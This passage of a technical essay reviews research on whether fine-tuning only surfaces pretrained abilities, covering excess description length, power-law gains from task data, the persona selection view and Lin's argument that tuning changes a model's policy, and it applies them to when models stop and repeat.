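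Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure what a model takes from its training data instead. They record its loss ℓᵢ on each example just before it trains on that example, then subtract the loss that the finished model has on the same number of new examples:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. Suppose a model gives the stop token after an answer a probability of 0.05 for the first 50 examples and 0.95 from then on. Encoding the token takes 4.32 bits at first and 0.07 bits later, so learning it takes about 212 bits, or 27 bytes. This excludes whatever the model has to learn about where not to stop.

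One example can be enough if the model only has to learn what kind of answer people want. Donoway and colleagues note that "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and that a single example answer settles which. *Bits That Count* applied the loss-based measure to real models and found that bringing out an existing capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. Loss can still miss improvements in answer quality. As LIMA trained, it became worse at predicting held-out Stack Exchange answers, while ChatGPT rated the answers LIMA generated more highly.

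Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of Anthropic, make a less mathematical argument in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. URIAL's success fits this account, as does the finding that features learned in pretraining usually carry over to the tuned model. Marks and colleagues aren't sure how complete the account is, and it has little to do with loops because it deals mainly with the Assistant's character.

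### Skills that keep improving

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, argued that studies like LIMA had looked at the wrong tasks. Chat answers mostly need a change of style, and judges compare them by preference. They therefore fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on mathematics, programming, instruction following and questions that take several steps, using up to 10,000 examples per task. Scores kept rising, roughly as a power of the number of examples *D*:

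$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

If *b* were 5, for example, doubling the data would multiply the score by 1.15. The formula must stop holding eventually, since no score can exceed 100%, but there was no sign that a few hundred examples were enough.

They also fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and compared it with versions trained on 1,000 examples of the task itself. GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

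| | Accuracy, LIMA data | Accuracy, task data | LIMA version preferred | Task version preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Questions in several steps | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On mathematics, the judge nearly always preferred the model that was usually wrong. This result seriously weakens any argument that rests on preferences, including part of LIMA's argument.

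Raghavendra and colleagues distinguished style from skill more directly by analysing formatting and reasoning errors separately. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 fine-tuning examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. They concluded that the superficial alignment hypothesis is an over-simplification at best.

They then tested whether a tuned model could use facts from after its pretraining. They collected 100 news events and wrote two questions about each, one direct and one that needed a further step. If the event was that Miley Cyrus had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, the harder question was who that artist's father was. The numbers show how many questions each version of Llama 3 8B answered correctly.

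| Version | Event in the prompt? | Direct | With a further step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | No | 8 | 12 |
| Tuned on reasoning | No | 32 | 27 |
| Base model | Yes | 49 | 34 |
| Tuned on LIMA | Yes | 58 | 48 |
| Tuned on reasoning | Yes | 86 | 71 |

Some of this gap must come from format. The base model missed half of the direct questions even when the prompt contained the answer, and a model tuned on the reasoning data learned to recall the event first and then work through the steps, which suits this test very well. But general question-answering format can't explain the whole gap, because the model tuned on LIMA had also learned to answer questions and was still 23 points behind on the harder ones.

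Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that their definition allows for such results because it includes the target score. Reaching 72% on GSM8K can be easy even if reaching 85% is hard. This reply seems fair, but it implies that the original claim was too broad.

None of this shows a change of kind. A score that rises smoothly with the amount of data shows a change of degree. Raghavendra and colleagues' results bear on how much of a tuned model's skill came from pretraining, which is a separate question because a skill can grow gradually during SFT and still come mostly from SFT.

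### A different policy or a filter

Zhicheng Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, rejects the idea, often paired with the superficial alignment hypothesis, that tuning puts a removable filter over a neutral core. SFT and preference tuning update the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so on this view they produce a different *policy*, meaning a different rule for what to write in each situation. The pretrained model wasn't neutral either, because its training text has its own norms and omissions.

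Lin's main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with public weights. The official app has filters that interrupt or overwrite answers on some political subjects, but the model also refuses such questions when run outside the app. Other groups fine-tuned the model on factual answers, which reduced these refusals without losing its reasoning ability. Lin concludes that the censorship in the weights is more than a removable layer over the model, but is not a fixed part of it.

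This is convincing as an account of where the change is. It doesn't show how large the change is, because the outputs of any tuned model can be written as those of its base model with new weights on them:

$$p_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; w(x, y)$$

The factor *w* is the ratio of the two models' probabilities, and it always exists if the models share a vocabulary, since softmax never gives zero. Every possible SFT run therefore "only reweights" the base model, including one that teaches it a new language. That description is informative only if *w* is simple, as it was with Hewitt and colleagues' three rules, because a complicated *w* would have to contain the new knowledge itself.

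### Whether the objections reach stopping and repetition

For ordinary questions, learning when to stop seems to be part of learning format. Raghavendra and colleagues trained their mathematics models to write a chain of smaller questions, a delimiter and then a final answer, and 100 examples removed most of the format errors. They didn't count how often a model kept writing past its answer, so this evidence is indirect. Still, a model that reliably reaches the final answer has learned most of what it needs to stop in the right place. Donoway and colleagues' theory also predicts that a model learns format early, because format contains little information.

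On hard problems, stopping at the right point also depends on detecting whether the answer is complete. The probability of stopping should be low in the middle of an incomplete proof and high at the end of a complete one, and distinguishing the two takes some of the skill needed to write the proof. *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop* deals with models that stop before their reasoning is complete. The calculation with a single *p* accounts for a model stopping more often, but not for it stopping at the right point.

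Repetition also falls into two cases. A higher probability of stopping can prevent loops that begin after the answer. But if a model loops in a list of constellations because it can't recall the next one, stopping sooner would only shorten the list, and completing it would still take knowledge. Raghavendra and colleagues' objection applies fully to such loops, and a few hundred examples of good style probably wouldn't fix them.

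Zhicheng Lin's objection applies to all of these behaviours, because SFT can affect them only by changing the weights, and a change made for one purpose can have side effects elsewhere. But a model can behave differently after tuning and still keep its old abilities. Llama 3's instruction-tuned models normally answer the user, yet in the Magpie experiment they still wrote the user's questions when the prompt stopped where the user's message would begin.
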